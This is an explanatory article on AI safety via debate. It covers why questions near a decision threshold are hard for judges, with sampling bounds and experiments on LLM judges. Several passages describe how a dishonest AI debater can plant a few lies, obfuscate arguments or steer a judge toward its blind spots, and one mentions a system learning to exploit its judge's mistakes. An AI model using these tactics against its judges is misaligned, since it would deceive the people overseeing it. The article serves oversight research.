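# Debates about values near a decision threshold, and the margin that debate theory assumes

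## What is a debate about whether a value clears a threshold?

AI safety by debate is a proposed method for supervising AI systems on questions that people cannot judge unaided. Two AI systems argue over an answer, and a weaker judge, either a person or a less capable AI model, decides which one wins. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) introduced the method at OpenAI in *AI safety via debate*. They started from the problem that ordinary training rewards a system for outputs that people approve of, even when people cannot reliably judge those outputs. A person can tell whether a simulated robot did a backflip well, but may have no idea whether a 100-page summary of the evidence on quantitative easing contains a mistake. A second system rewarded for exposing the mistake could show the person where to look.

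Two debaters see a question and each states an answer. They then take turns making brief statements up to a limit, and a judge picks the winner. The game is zero-sum, meaning that whatever one debater gains, the other loses. In the original design, the debaters choose their own answers, so both may give the same one. The method depends on a claim that Irving and colleagues call empirical, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." If that holds, honesty is the best strategy, and self-play (training in which a system plays against copies of itself, as AlphaZero did to learn Go) should push the debaters towards it.

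"AI Safety via Debate" illustrates debate with a question about where to go on holiday. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge never sees a full comparison of the two places, because the exchange follows a single path through the tree of all possible arguments. That path is evidence about the whole tree only because each debater chose its strongest reply at every step.

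The evidence that this works is encouraging in places but uneven overall. In the first experiment, the judge was an image classifier that saw six pixels of a handwritten digit. It named the digit correctly 59.4% of the time when the pixels were random, and 88.9% when an honest and a lying debater took turns choosing them. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested arguments in ordinary language and found that debate raised human judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, but weaker AI judges showed no comparable gain in most settings. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) found a benefit in three of five pairings of debater and judge. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) used debate in training on mathematics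 problems. A system that trained without an opponent soon learned to exploit its judge's mistakes, while debate kept the judge reliable for much longer.

### From a large claim to a small one

Debate can address claims beyond the judge's understanding because it is recursive. The debaters replace a large claim with smaller and smaller ones until they reach one the judge can settle. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes a debater that has written a large change to a program. Its opponent says that one function returns the wrong value on a certain input. The first debater traces the function step by step, the opponent disputes one step that calls a software library, and the argument narrows to which version of the library is in use. A human judge can look that up without reading the rest of the code.

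Counting primes gives a cleaner version. Alice states how many primes there are below some large number x and how many are below half of x. If her total is wrong, her count for at least one half must be wrong. Bob names a half with a wrong count, Alice splits it again, and they continue until a single number remains, which the judge tests for primality. For a range of about a million numbers, this takes twenty halvings.

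Irving and colleagues showed that, with perfect play, a judge in a debate who can run only polynomial-time checks (roughly, checks whose running time stays manageable as the question grows) can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a manageable amount of memory, however long it takes. A judge who checks a proposed answer with no opponent to criticise it can settle only problems in NP, which is presumably a much smaller class. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, proved that for any problem debate can efficiently decide, the judge needs to inspect a number of bits that grows only logarithmically with the question's length.

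Both results give the debaters unlimited computing power, which Bob needs to count the primes in a half and so always name the wrong one. When debaters have limits, a dishonest one can split an easy question into parts so hard that neither side can find the flaw. This is called the obfuscated arguments problem. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano describe running into it when people debated physics questions, where the dishonest side could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. The standard illustration is a number that is the product of two enormous primes. A fast test shows that the number is composite, but nobody knows an efficient way to find its factors. A dishonest debater can claim that the number is prime, divide the range of possible factors into intervals, and claim that each interval contains none. Both debaters know that some interval contains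 a factor, but the honest one doesn't know which. The honest debater can only reply that each claim has a small chance of being wrong, which is also what a dishonest debater would say against a long, correct argument. Barnes and Christiano concluded that one can trust an argument only if a random search would find its flaws, either because the argument is small or because only a large number of flaws could make it wrong.

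That last condition, robustness, is where closeness to a threshold comes in.

### Turning a quantity into a yes-or-no question

Most theorems about debate concern questions with a yes-or-no answer. In the 2018 paper, the judge is an algorithm that returns one bit, true or false. Later papers use the term "language" for the set of all inputs whose right answer is yes. Yes-or-no questions are convenient for theorists because complexity theory sorts such problems into classes such as NP and PSPACE, which can then be used to state results about debate, and because exactly one of two debaters who give opposite answers is right. In principle, restricting debate to these questions loses little generality. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) point out in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* that standard reductions extend their results to longer answers. Such reductions usually recover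 the answer piece by piece through a series of yes-or-no questions.

But much of what people want judged comes in degrees, such as how good an essay is, how likely a plan is to fail, or how much a policy would benefit the people it affects. To debate such a quantity in the standard form, someone fixes a threshold t and asks whether the value v is above it, which is called a threshold question. Repeating the question with different thresholds can narrow down v itself. The 2018 paper that introduced debate already includes a diagram of a debate over whether a game has a value of at most 4.

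The margin is the distance between the true value and the threshold, |v − t|. A case is near-threshold if its margin is too small for the debate protocol, at its chosen settings, to guarantee the right verdict. The same case can therefore be near-threshold for a debate that consults the judge only a few times but not for one that consults the judge a thousand times.

Once a threshold t is fixed, the answer depends only on which side of it the value v falls. With t at 0.5, values of 0.49 and 0.51 have opposite answers although they are almost the same, and 0.51 has the same answer as 0.99. An error of 0.02 in estimating v can therefore make the answer wrong when v is close to t, but has no effect on it when v is farther away.

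Debate can be set up without this cliff. In *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, Kovařík and Carey (2019) let each debater answer with a number between 0 and 1. After the judge hears the arguments and forms a final estimate, each debater's reward is the opponent's distance from that estimate minus its own. If the judge ends at 0.52 and the debaters said 0.51 and 0.60, the first receives 0.08 − 0.01 = 0.07 and the second loses 0.07. A slightly wrong number is then only a slightly worse answer. The yes-or-no form is therefore a choice, but the theorems about debaters with limited computing power use it, and those are the ones that matter for real AI systems.

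### The judge, and what a guarantee promises

Debate theorists treat human judgement as an oracle. A debater or the judge can submit a small question and receive a 0 or a 1, but nobody can see how the answer was reached. In the simplest models, the same question always gets the same answer. The 2023 paper by Brown-Cohen and colleagues also covers an oracle that answers at random, where each query returns 1 with some fixed probability, independently of the others. This is more realistic, because ten reviewers asked whether a study has a serious flaw will probably not agree. The AI judge in the experiments of Kenton and colleagues also varies between runs, so they sample it eight times and give each debater a reward equal to its share of the votes. A debater that wins six of the eight receives 0.75 and its opponent 0.25.

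When the judge is random, even the smallest question involves a graded quantity, the probability that the judge answers yes. Brown-Cohen and colleagues have the debaters argue about this probability directly. In their example, a researcher wants a review of whether caffeine helps students learn, and one debater leaves out a study, claiming it has a clear methodological flaw. That debater must also state how likely a human rater is to agree, say 3/4. If the opponent objects, human raters judge the question, and the first debater wins if the share who see the flaw is close enough to 3/4.

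In this setting, a claim is "true" if the judge's own answers to all the small questions beneath it, combined in the agreed way, give a yes. The honest debater argues for the answer that this exhaustive process would give, and the dishonest debater argues against it. If every human rater shares the same mistaken belief about caffeine, an honest debater in this sense will defend the mistake. The 2023 paper acknowledges that how debate works when the oracle is wrong about some questions is an open problem.

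A protocol should guarantee completeness and soundness. Completeness means that a debater who argues for a true claim can win, whatever the opponent does. Soundness means that an honest opponent can beat a debater who argues for a false claim. Neither guarantee can be absolute when the judge's answers are random, so the definition in the 2023 paper uses two numbers, c above one half and s below it. An honest debater with a true claim must be able to win with probability at least c, and an honest opponent must be able to limit a debater with a false claim to a winning probability of at most s. Repeating the debate and taking the majority verdict then makes errors as rare as desired. Soundness alone is not enough, because a judge who rejects every claim is perfectly sound but never lets a true claim win.

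### Two literatures on the same drug

In the prover-estimator paper, Brown-Cohen and colleagues use the simple example of whether a majority of the studies on a drug show that it works. The value v is the share of studies that are sound and favourable, and the threshold t is one half. The debaters split the question into one subclaim per study, that the study is sound and shows an effect, and the majority of the answers decides the question.

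Suppose there are 300 studies. In the first situation, 200 are favourable, so v is two-thirds and the margin is one-sixth. In the second, 153 are favourable, so v is 51% and the margin is one-hundredth. The correct answer is yes in both situations. The judge would have to misread 50 favourable studies as unfavourable to eliminate the majority in the first situation, but only three in the second. A judge who misreads 2% of the studies makes six errors. Six errors cannot change the first verdict, but they change the second if at least five of them are on favourable studies.

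A dishonest debater can introduce errors deliberately. Suppose only 150 of the 300 studies are favourable, so there is no majority. Claiming that 200 are favourable requires lying about at least 50 studies, but claiming 153 requires lying about only three. Those three false subclaims would sit among 150 true ones, which is much the kind of argument that Barnes and Christiano thought nobody could safely trust. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives the extreme case, in which 50 of 99 papers are favourable and getting a single paper wrong flips the result.

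They make the debater who relies on such an argument lose. The prover-estimator protocol likewise guarantees victory to an honest debater only if its argument meets a stability condition, which limits how much small errors in the subclaims can change the conclusion. Both papers defend this as common sense, on the grounds that people should distrust an argument that needs many fuzzy judgements to be exactly right. That seems sound as advice about arguments, but it is harder to accept when the argument is fragile because the true value is close to the threshold, and not because of how the debater chose to argue. If 153 of 300 studies are favourable, then yes is the correct answer, and the debater who gives it has done nothing wrong. That debater may be able to find a sturdier argument for the same conclusion, but there may not be one.

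Some theorems about debate between computationally limited debaters hold even when the value is close to the threshold. The 2023 paper by Brown-Cohen and colleagues sets no condition on closeness when the judge always gives the same answer to the same question and the debaters can work through the whole computation themselves. When the judge's answers are random, or the debaters must settle a claim without working through everything it depends on, the theorems need conditions that exclude close cases or make them take more resources to settle. How much of debate's guarantee depends on having a consistent judge and debaters who can do the whole computation?

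## Why is the question hardest when the value is close to the threshold?

Closeness to the threshold makes a question harder only when something in the process is imperfect. A judge who never erred and had time to read everything would find it no harder to decide whether most of 300 studies were favourable if 151 were than if 299 were. But a judge's answers may vary at random or be biased towards one side, or a debater may plant errors. More sampling overcomes random variation, though it takes more work. It doesn't correct bias, and it exposes planted errors only if there are enough of them for the sample to be likely to include one.

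### Random variation

Suppose the judge says yes to a question with probability 1/2 + m, independently each time, and the threshold is one half, so that m is the margin. Someone asks n times and goes with the majority. The average number of yeses is n(1/2 + m), which is mn more than half. The majority can therefore be wrong only if the count falls at least mn below its average. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far a sum of independent random quantities strays from its average, the probability of such a shortfall is at most e^(−2nm²). To keep the error rate below δ, it is enough to have

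n ≥ ln(1/δ) / (2m²).

da Silveira and Smid (2020), in *An Instance-Based Algorithm for Deciding the Bias of a Coin*, give this calculation for any threshold. For 95% confidence, the formula comes to about 1.5/m², so halving the margin quadruples the number of samples. The square is there because chance variation in an average shrinks only with the square root of the number of samples.

| Margin m | Judge says yes | Samples that guarantee 95% (Hoeffding) | Fewest samples that could give 95% (approximate) |
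|---|---|---|---|
| 0.17 | 67% of the time | 52 | 20 |
| 0.05 | 55% | 600 | 270 |
| 0.01 | 51% | 14,979 | 6,800 |
| 0.001 | 50.1% | 1,497,867 | 680,000 |

The last column comes from a normal approximation and assumes we already know that the probability is either 1/2 + m or 1/2 − m. Majority vote is the best possible rule in that situation, so no other rule would need fewer samples. Hoeffding's formula overstates the number of samples needed by a factor of a little over two, but both columns grow as 1/m².

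Aleksandrs Slivkins's textbook, *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019), has a proof that this growth is unavoidable. It compares a fair coin with one that lands heads with probability 1/2 + m. Each flip adds an amount of order m² to the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how different the two coins look. After n flips, the probability of any event, such as a rule answering "biased", can differ between the two coins by at most 2m√n. A rule that is right 99% of the time with either coin needs a difference of at least 0.98, so n must be at least 0.24/m². The proof doesn't depend on how the rule works, so it applies to every rule.

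If each judgement takes five minutes, human judges would need about 1,250 hours to produce the 14,979 samples for a margin of 0.01, and that is for a single small question. The number of samples also matters for AI judges. Kenton and colleagues took eight votes and broke ties with a coin toss. A majority decided this way is right 95% of the time only if the judge favours the right side on about 78% of its runs.

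The same arithmetic applies to election audits. *A Gentle Introduction to Risk-Limiting Audits* (Lindeman and Stark, 2012) describes an audit that draws ballots at random until there is strong evidence that the reported winner won, with at most a 10% chance of missing a wrong result. The number of ballots needed depends heavily on the winner's margin over 50% and hardly at all on the size of the electorate. If the winner's true share is 60%, the audit is expected to examine 120 ballots. At 55%, half the margin, it is expected to examine four times as many, 480, and at 52% it is expected to examine 3,860. The inverse-square rule alone would give 3,000 at 52%, but the audit also subtracts one point from the winner's reported share as a safety allowance, which removes half of the two-point margin.

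The formula for n requires m, which nobody knows in advance, since anyone who knew m would very nearly know the value itself. The procedure of da Silveira and Smid starts by assuming a margin of one half, takes the number of samples that margin requires, and stops if the observed share differs from the threshold by at least the assumed margin. Otherwise it halves the assumed margin and tries again. The expected number of samples is of order (ln ln(1/m) + ln(1/δ))/m², and the extra double logarithm grows very slowly. *On the Optimal Sample Complexity for Best Arm Identification* (Chen and Li, 2015) discusses an older lower bound by Farrell, which shows that some extra sampling of this kind is unavoidable. If the value is exactly at the threshold, the procedure will probably never stop; with δ at 5%, it runs forever at least 90% of the time. Anyone using such a procedure in a debate needs a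 limit on the number of samples and a rule for who wins if the procedure reaches that limit.

Close cases also require more memory. Aaronson and Drucker, in *Advice Coins for Classical and Quantum Computation* (2011), cite a result that a machine with a fixed number of internal states needs on the order of 1/ε of them to tell a fair coin from one whose probability of heads differs by ε, however many flips it processes. A judge who keeps only a rough running impression will therefore miss a small margin even with unlimited samples.

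### Many thresholds at once

A debate about a large claim may depend on dozens of graded questions, and they won't all be equally close to the threshold. Locatelli, Gutzeit and Carpentier (2016), in *An optimal algorithm for the Thresholding Bandit Problem*, worked out how these differences affect the difficulty of the task. In a "bandit" problem, named after the slot machine, a learner chooses which of several options to sample next, and each sample is a noisy reading of that option's average. In the thresholding version, the learner has a fixed number of samples and must say which averages are above a threshold. They compare this to an exam, in which everyone above the mark passes, rather than a contest for the top places.

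They found that the difficulty of the whole task depends on a number H, the sum of 1/m² over all the options. With T samples, the probability of making any mistake falls roughly as e^(−cT/H) for a constant c, and no method can beat a bound of the same form, even one given every margin beforehand. Suppose a claim has ten parts, nine with a margin of 0.2 and one with a margin of 0.01. Each easy part contributes 25 to H and the close one contributes 10,000, so the close part accounts for 98% of the difficulty. *The Batch Complexity of Bandit Pure Exploration* (2025) includes a short proof that multiplying every margin by x multiplies the number of samples needed by 1/x².

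At each step, Locatelli and colleagues' algorithm samples the option with the smallest estimated margin multiplied by the square root of the number of times it has been sampled. It therefore soon stops sampling the clear cases and uses most of its samples on the close ones. This takes many fewer samples than measuring every option to the same precision. *The Price of List Replicability* (2026) restates the standard result that estimating d probabilities to accuracy ε takes on the order of d/ε² samples. Ignoring constants, that is 100,000 samples for ten parts at an accuracy of 0.01, compared with an H of 10,225.

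The algorithm also accepts a tolerance ε, a band on either side of the threshold within which mistakes don't count. Each option then contributes 1/(m + ε)² to H. In the ten-part example, a tolerance of 0.05 cuts H from 10,225 to about 420, because the close part no longer needs a reliable answer. But such a tolerance doesn't suit a debate whose final verdict depends on the close part, since a mistake there could still make the verdict wrong.

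### A judge who leans

This assumes that the judge's errors cancel out. Suppose instead that 51% of the studies in a very large literature are favourable, and that a judge reads a random sample of them. The judge recognises every unfavourable study but misreads 4% of the favourable ones as unfavourable. The judge then classifies each sampled study as favourable with probability 0.51 × 0.96 = 0.4896, which is below one half.

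| Studies read | Wrong verdict, accurate judge | Wrong verdict, judge who leans |
|---|---|---|
| 101 | 42% | 58% |
| 1,001 | 26% | 74% |
| 10,001 | 2% | 98% |

The same judge's errors would not change the verdict if two-thirds of the studies were favourable, because 0.67 × 0.96 is still 0.64. The outcome depends on whether the bias b, the amount by which the judge's average answer is shifted towards the wrong side, exceeds the margin m. If b is smaller than m, sampling still works, but the effective margin shrinks to m − b and it takes more samples. For example, a margin of 0.03 and a bias of 0.02 leave an effective margin of 0.01, which requires nine times as many samples. If b is larger than m, each additional sample makes the wrong verdict more certain.

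Errors in both directions are less dangerous than one-sided errors. A judge who misreads 4% of favourable studies and 4% of unfavourable ones counts 50.92% as favourable, so the margin shrinks from 0.01 to 0.0092 and the verdict does not change. But there is no reason to expect people to be free of one-sided errors. *Confirmation Bias*, by Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, warns that human evaluators' biases can produce systematic errors when they supervise stronger AI systems. An AI judge is easy to run repeatedly, which helps with random variation, but a bias that comes from the model's training will be present in every run.

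Many real errors are partly shared. Ten reviewers who learned from the same textbook may make the same mistake, and studies from one laboratory may have the same flaw. If each pair of readings has correlation r, n readings are worth only n/(1 + (n − 1)r) independent ones. When r is only 0.01, a thousand readings are worth about 91 independent ones, and no number of readings is worth more than 100. A hundred independent readings are enough for 95% confidence only when the margin is about 0.08 or more. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* lists debate among the methods that may fail because they have no good way to combine correlated evidence.

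Geoffrey Irving distinguishes noise from bias in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*. A procedure can overcome noise by sampling the judge enough times, but if the judge is systematically wrong about a question, the procedure has to ask different questions. Irving proposes letting the debater who attacks a claim overwrite the judge's answers on a small fraction ε of questions. With debaters of unlimited power, the other side can then win if and only if it has an argument that survives an ε-fraction of errors. For example, if 153 of 300 studies are favourable, it is true that most are favourable, but an ε of 1% lets the attacker overwrite three answers, which lowers the count to 150 and defeats the claim. The claim would survive if 200 studies were favourable.

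Irving also points out that the fraction of questions a judge gets wrong depends on which questions are counted. A judge may be wrong about only 1% of the questions people normally ask, yet trained debaters could steer the argument towards strange questions that nearly all fall within that 1%. The margin therefore has to be larger than the bias on the questions the debaters end up asking, and one debater has a motive to make that bias large.

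### A debater who lies

A value close to the threshold helps a dishonest debater when nobody knows where the lie is. The small margin does no harm if the honest debater knows exactly where the lie is and can point the judge to it.

If a debate is about the majority verdict of nine studies, the verdict is yes when at least five are favourable. A dishonest debater who wants a no must misreport enough favourable studies to bring the count down to four, which takes fewer misreports the closer the true count is to five.

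| Favourable studies | Lies needed | Minimal sets of studies whose reversal changes the verdict | Most such sets with no study in common |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 of 9 | 5 | 126 | 1 |
| 8 of 9 | 4 | 70 | 2 |
| 7 of 9 | 3 | 35 | 2 |
| 6 of 9 | 2 | 15 | 3 |
| 5 of 9 | 1 | 5 | 5 |

At 6 of 9, lying about any two of the six favourable studies changes the verdict, which gives 15 minimal sets. At 5 of 9, lying about any one of the five is enough, which gives five. The last column counts the minimal sets that don't overlap, and it rises from three to five. It is a better measure of how many separate places there are to attack the verdict than the total number of sets, because the 15 pairs overlap heavily and each requires two lies. Complexity theorists call a set of inputs whose joint reversal changes the output a sensitive block. *Decision Tree Complexity versus Block Sensitivity and Degree* (2022)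 defines block sensitivity as the largest number of non-overlapping sensitive blocks.

With more studies, the lies become hard to find by checking at random. Suppose a debater falsely claims that a majority of 300 studies are favourable and lists 151 of them as proof. If only 100 are favourable, at least 51 entries are false, and checking eight at random gives a better than 95% chance of finding one. If 147 are favourable, a margin of 0.01, only four entries need to be false, and the judge needs 79 checks for the same chance. If exactly 150 are favourable, only one entry needs to be false, and the judge would have to check 144 of the 151.

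This still takes less work than estimating the share of favourable studies from scratch, because the debater has committed to an answer on each study and one exposed lie is enough. Lindeman and Stark describe the same reduction in work for election audits. If the voting system keeps a record of how it read each ballot, auditors can compare individual records with the paper. If they find no errors, the number of ballots they need to check is about 4.8 divided by the winner's lead as a share of all ballots cast. In a two-candidate race that ends 52% to 48%, that is 120 ballots instead of 3,860. The number grows as 1/m rather than 1/m² because the auditors are looking for wrong records instead of measuring a share, and a wrong result would require a certain number of wrong records.

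A dishonest debater can take away much of this advantage, for example by telling many small lies. Suppose an essay's quality is the average of twenty marks out of 100, the true average is 49.5, and the pass mark is 50. Adding 20 points to one mark would make the essay pass, but an opponent would notice. Adding one point to each of the twenty marks raises the average by the same amount, but the opponent must then convince a judge that a mark should be 60 rather than 61. Each mark is now a question with a tiny margin, so breaking up the claim has replaced one close question with twenty.

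Another way is to make the subclaims hard to check, as in the argument about prime factors. Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider a claim with q parts, one of them false, where neither debater can do better than guess which. If the debate continues into one part chosen at random, it reaches the false one with probability 1/q. If the dishonest debater splits that part in the same way, the probability of reaching the error after two rounds is 1/q². With ten parts and three rounds, the probability is one in a thousand, so the judge will nearly always end up checking a true claim.

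### Close is different from vague

A threshold question can be hard in all these ways and still have a definite answer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* entry distinguishes relative from absolute borderline cases. People may be unable to tell by looking whether a boy is obese, but his mother can calculate his body mass index, so the case is borderline only relative to a method. In an absolute case, such as asking for the maximum height of a short man, no measurement will settle the question, because the question itself is incomplete. Near-threshold cases are relative borderline cases. Whether more than half of 300 studies meet fixed criteria has a right answer, and the formulas above show how much work it takes to find it.

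Debate theory does, however, turn some vague questions into close ones. It can replace "Is this essay good?", which may have no answer for a middling essay, with "Would more than half of human raters call it good?", which has an answer even if the share is 50.4%. But raters are most likely to split evenly over the essays for which "good" is vague, so the new question will often have its smallest margins there. It is also a different question, since according to the encyclopedia entry, someone who settles a vague case by stipulating a sharp meaning has changed the subject. A debate over the 50.4% essay could require tens of thousands of judgements and establish only whether most raters would call it good.

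## What do experiments show about judges in close cases?

Both human and AI judges do worse in closer cases, as the sampling argument predicts. But many of their errors in these cases come from bias rather than chance, so asking the same judge again does little to remove them.

Most of the evidence comes from experiments that don't involve debate. Developers often have a language model compare two answers to the same request, and researchers check its choices against people's. This comparison is a threshold question in which the value is the difference in quality between the answers and the threshold is zero. Two answers of nearly equal quality are therefore a close case.

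### Accuracy and the size of the gap

Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, tested GPT-5 as a judge on 7,000 pairs of chatbot answers. Each answer had a reference score that stood in for its true quality. When GPT-5 rated each answer separately from 0 to 100, it gave both answers the same rating in 60% of pairs. Landesberg then asked it directly which answer was better. In 3,662 of the tied pairs, the reference scores differed. On these pairs, GPT-5 picked a winner 98% of the time, and its accuracy was 78.5%. Accuracy rose steadily with the gap between the reference scores, from 66.3% for small gaps to 94.1% for large ones.

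A judge's overall accuracy therefore depends on how many easy pairs the test contains. When the answers came from similar systems and GPT-5 rated each one separately, it ranked 67.6% of the pairs correctly, excluding ties. Adding pairs with one deliberately bad answer raised its accuracy to 88.2%, although it was no better at the hard pairs.

*ReFigBench* (2026) gives a finer breakdown. AI systems rebuilt figures from scientific papers as editable slides, and GPT-5.4 gave 10,000 of these slides a score out of 100. People also picked a winner from a pair of slides 2,990 times.

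| Difference between the judge's two scores | Agreement with people, one run | Agreement with people, average of three runs |
|---|---|---|
| Under 2 points | 46.7% | 53.2% |
| 2 to 5 points | 58.2% | 60.7% |
| 5 to 10 points | 70.2% | 75.7% |
| 10 points or more | 87.0% | 90.9% |

The judge's scores for the same slide had a standard deviation of 3 to 4 points across runs, so a difference of under two points means very little. But random variation explains only some of the judge's disagreement with people. Averaging three runs raised overall agreement from 72.4% to 75.1%, whereas a majority of three would have agreed with people 81% of the time if the errors in different runs had been unrelated. The judge evidently disagreed with people about many of the same pairs each time, either because it was biased or because the human choices were unreliable. Two people comparing the same pair of slides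 agreed only 59.1% of the time.

The table sorts pairs by the judge's own scores, so its first row contains pairs that the judge could not separate, some of which may not have been close. Landesberg sorted pairs by the reference scores, so Landesberg's figures are better evidence about closeness.

### Judges with a fixed lean

Many AI judges tend to favour an answer for its position, whether first or second. Shi, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Judging the Judges*, measured this position bias in 15 models, mostly from 2023 and 2024, by showing them each pair of answers in both orders. The better judges gave very consistent verdicts when the order stayed the same. On one set of questions, GPT-4 gave its most common verdict 97% of the time, but when the order was swapped, it kept the same winner in only 82% of pairs.

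The judges were least consistent when the answers seemed about equally good, but the method guarantees part of this result. Shi and colleagues measured the gap in quality by how far a model's win rate was from one half, and they counted a verdict that flipped when the answers were reordered as half a win. If a judge's verdict flipped on every pair, the measured gap would be zero, even between a good model and a bad one. *Language Models Should be Used to Surface the Unwritten Code of Science* (2025) avoids this problem by using review scores to measure the gap in quality between paired research papers. Judges were again more consistent when the gap was larger, but the relationship, though statistically significant, was weak.

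Position bias can make a judge look undecided. In *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (2026), AI judges voted on each pair of answers four times, twice in each order. With random sampling turned off, one judge, a Qwen model, split its votes two against two 929 times. In 905 of those splits, it chose whichever answer came first all four times. If the order had made no difference, the judge should have stuck to one position in about as many splits as it switched between them. It stuck to one position in 909 splits and switched in 19. Asking this judge again in the same order would repeat the error. Showing it both orders cancels the bias but leaves a tie.

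Repeating the same question can miss position bias. *Reliability without Validity* (2026), which covers 21 AI judges and about 541,000 judgments, reports two judges that were highly consistent on repetition but had severe position bias. People show position bias too. The annotators in *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) favoured the second of two responses, especially when they called one only slightly better.

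A judge who looks at a single answer and either accepts or rejects it can't have a position bias of this kind, but can be too strict or too lenient. Such judgments are also closer to the threshold questions of debate. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) compares 60 designs for such judges, which were 96.5% accurate on average. Switching from one model to another changed accuracy by an average of 1.2 percentage points overall, but by 12.7 points on ambiguous items. On borderline items, called "near-agreement" in the paper, the rate of leniency ranged from 0% for GPT-5.5 and two other models to 100% for Gemini 3.7 Flash. More detailed instructions made judges stricter, especially on these items. So a judge's strictness or leniency can decide borderline items even if it hardly matters on clear ones, and the verdict then depends on the choice of model and the wording of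 its instructions.

### Does the judge know when a case is close?

One possible remedy is to let the judge call a case too close to decide, but that works only if the judge can recognise close cases. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) tests AI judges under increasingly strict instructions that warn against superficial preferences. The judges nearly always called a tie on pairs that people called ties 96% of the time. They matched people less well on pairs in which both answers reached the right conclusion but one left out or weakened a necessary step. People called 9% of these pairs ties, while under one of the stricter sets of instructions Claude called 42% of them ties and DeepSeek 33%.

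*When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (2026) reports something similar for search results. Models compared pairs of passages that differed in relevance and declared a tie in about 24% to 45% of them, although they were right more than 85% of the time when they did choose. Their confidence was almost the same whether they were right or wrong.

Landesberg tested whether GPT-5's uncertainty could show when consulting the reference scores was worthwhile. The difference between the model's two highest ratings was zero 99% of the time, so it was useless for this. Asking the model for a 95% confidence interval around each rating worked better. Interval width correlated at 0.26 with the benefit of consulting the reference scores, and consulting them for the quarter of cases with the widest intervals captured 26% of the possible improvement. But the intervals were too narrow and contained the reference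 value only 74% of the time. A debate protocol that relied on a judge like this to flag close cases would miss many of them.

### People and reward models

Researchers usually score AI judges against human choices, which are less reliable in close cases. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 comparisons after three days. They preferred the same response again in 34 of 46 comparisons (73.9%) where they had first called it much better, and in 17 of 29 (58.6%) where they had called it slightly better. These samples are too small to rule out chance as the reason for the difference.

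*Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) includes a much larger check, with 7,165 votes from HelpSteer3, a public collection of human preferences. When the other annotators preferred one response only slightly, the remaining annotator agreed with them 96.35% of the time, compared with 100% when their preference was stronger. But the check counted a vote only if all the other annotators agreed on which response was better, so these figures overstate how consistent people are.

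Disagreement is much more common in unfiltered data. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, examined two collections totalling about 22,000 pairs and found that annotators diverged on 39% of the pairs in one and 24% in the other. More than three-quarters of the disagreements involved matters such as the length or complexity of a response, or an ambiguous request. Most disagreements reflected differences in taste rather than mistakes. If 51% of people prefer one response because tastes are divided, asking more people will measure that share more precisely but won't move it away from one half.

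This also makes Landesberg's 66.3% harder to interpret. Suppose the reference scores pick the better answer in 80% of close pairs, and their errors are unrelated to the judge's. A judge who was right 77% of the time would then agree with the scores only 66% of the time. AI judges may therefore be better at close cases than these tests suggest, or worse if they have the same biases as the reference scores.

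Researchers often handle unreliable labels by discarding close cases. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* tests models only on comparisons where people called one response much better. *HelpSteer2-Preference* excludes pairs whose average rating is near zero, and Zhang and colleagues note that the public version of the earlier HelpSteer2 data leaves out samples with high disagreement. This is a reasonable way to get cleaner data, but a judge that does well on the remaining data has been tested on few close cases.

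Reward models don't separate close cases from clear ones very well either. These models learn from human preferences to score responses, and their scores guide the training of other models. Zhang and colleagues tested Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, a leading reward model of 2024. When annotators agreed that one response was better, the model gave the response it favoured an average probability of 0.84 of being better. When most annotators called the pair a tie, the average was still 0.76. These figures measure confidence rather than accuracy, but training on such rewards would push a system almost as hard when two responses were tied as when one was clearly better.

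### Debate experiments

Debate experiments offer even less evidence about close cases. Researchers need to know the right answer to score the judge, so they mostly use questions that clearly have one, such as the mathematics problems in Kenton and colleagues' experiments. These questions can be very hard without involving a quantity near a threshold.

At least one team has implemented prover-estimator debate, in which a prover makes claims and splits them into parts, and an estimator assigns each part a probability. *When Debate Fails* (Guan and Hou, 2026) used multiple-choice questions about long passages, with two copies of a small language model (Llama 3.2, one billion parameters) as prover and estimator. The prover started by splitting up the claim that a given answer was correct, and once the estimator had assigned probabilities, the prover chose which part to pursue. A stronger model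 checked the last, smallest claim several times, and the majority verdict counted. Training rewarded the estimator for accurate probabilities and the prover for exposing inaccurate ones and reaching correct answers.

The training failed. The estimator's accuracy stayed at around 60%, and the prover's average reward was mostly negative. Models with three and eight billion parameters showed no clear improvement either. In a sample debate, the prover's subclaims had little to do with the claim they were meant to support, and the estimator gave probabilities near 0.5 throughout, although it had access to the passage.

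Guan and Hou attribute the failure to a mismatch between the incentives in the theory and what gradient-based training can learn. They may be right, but the experiment doesn't establish it. The prover barely changed during training, so it never learned to respond to the incentives, and models this small may be unable to split up claims coherently. The experiment also didn't test for obfuscated arguments or vary the margin. It took a majority vote on the last claim to reflect the theory's stability condition, but the vote only makes the judge more consistent. Small errors in the subclaims can still change the answer to the main claim.

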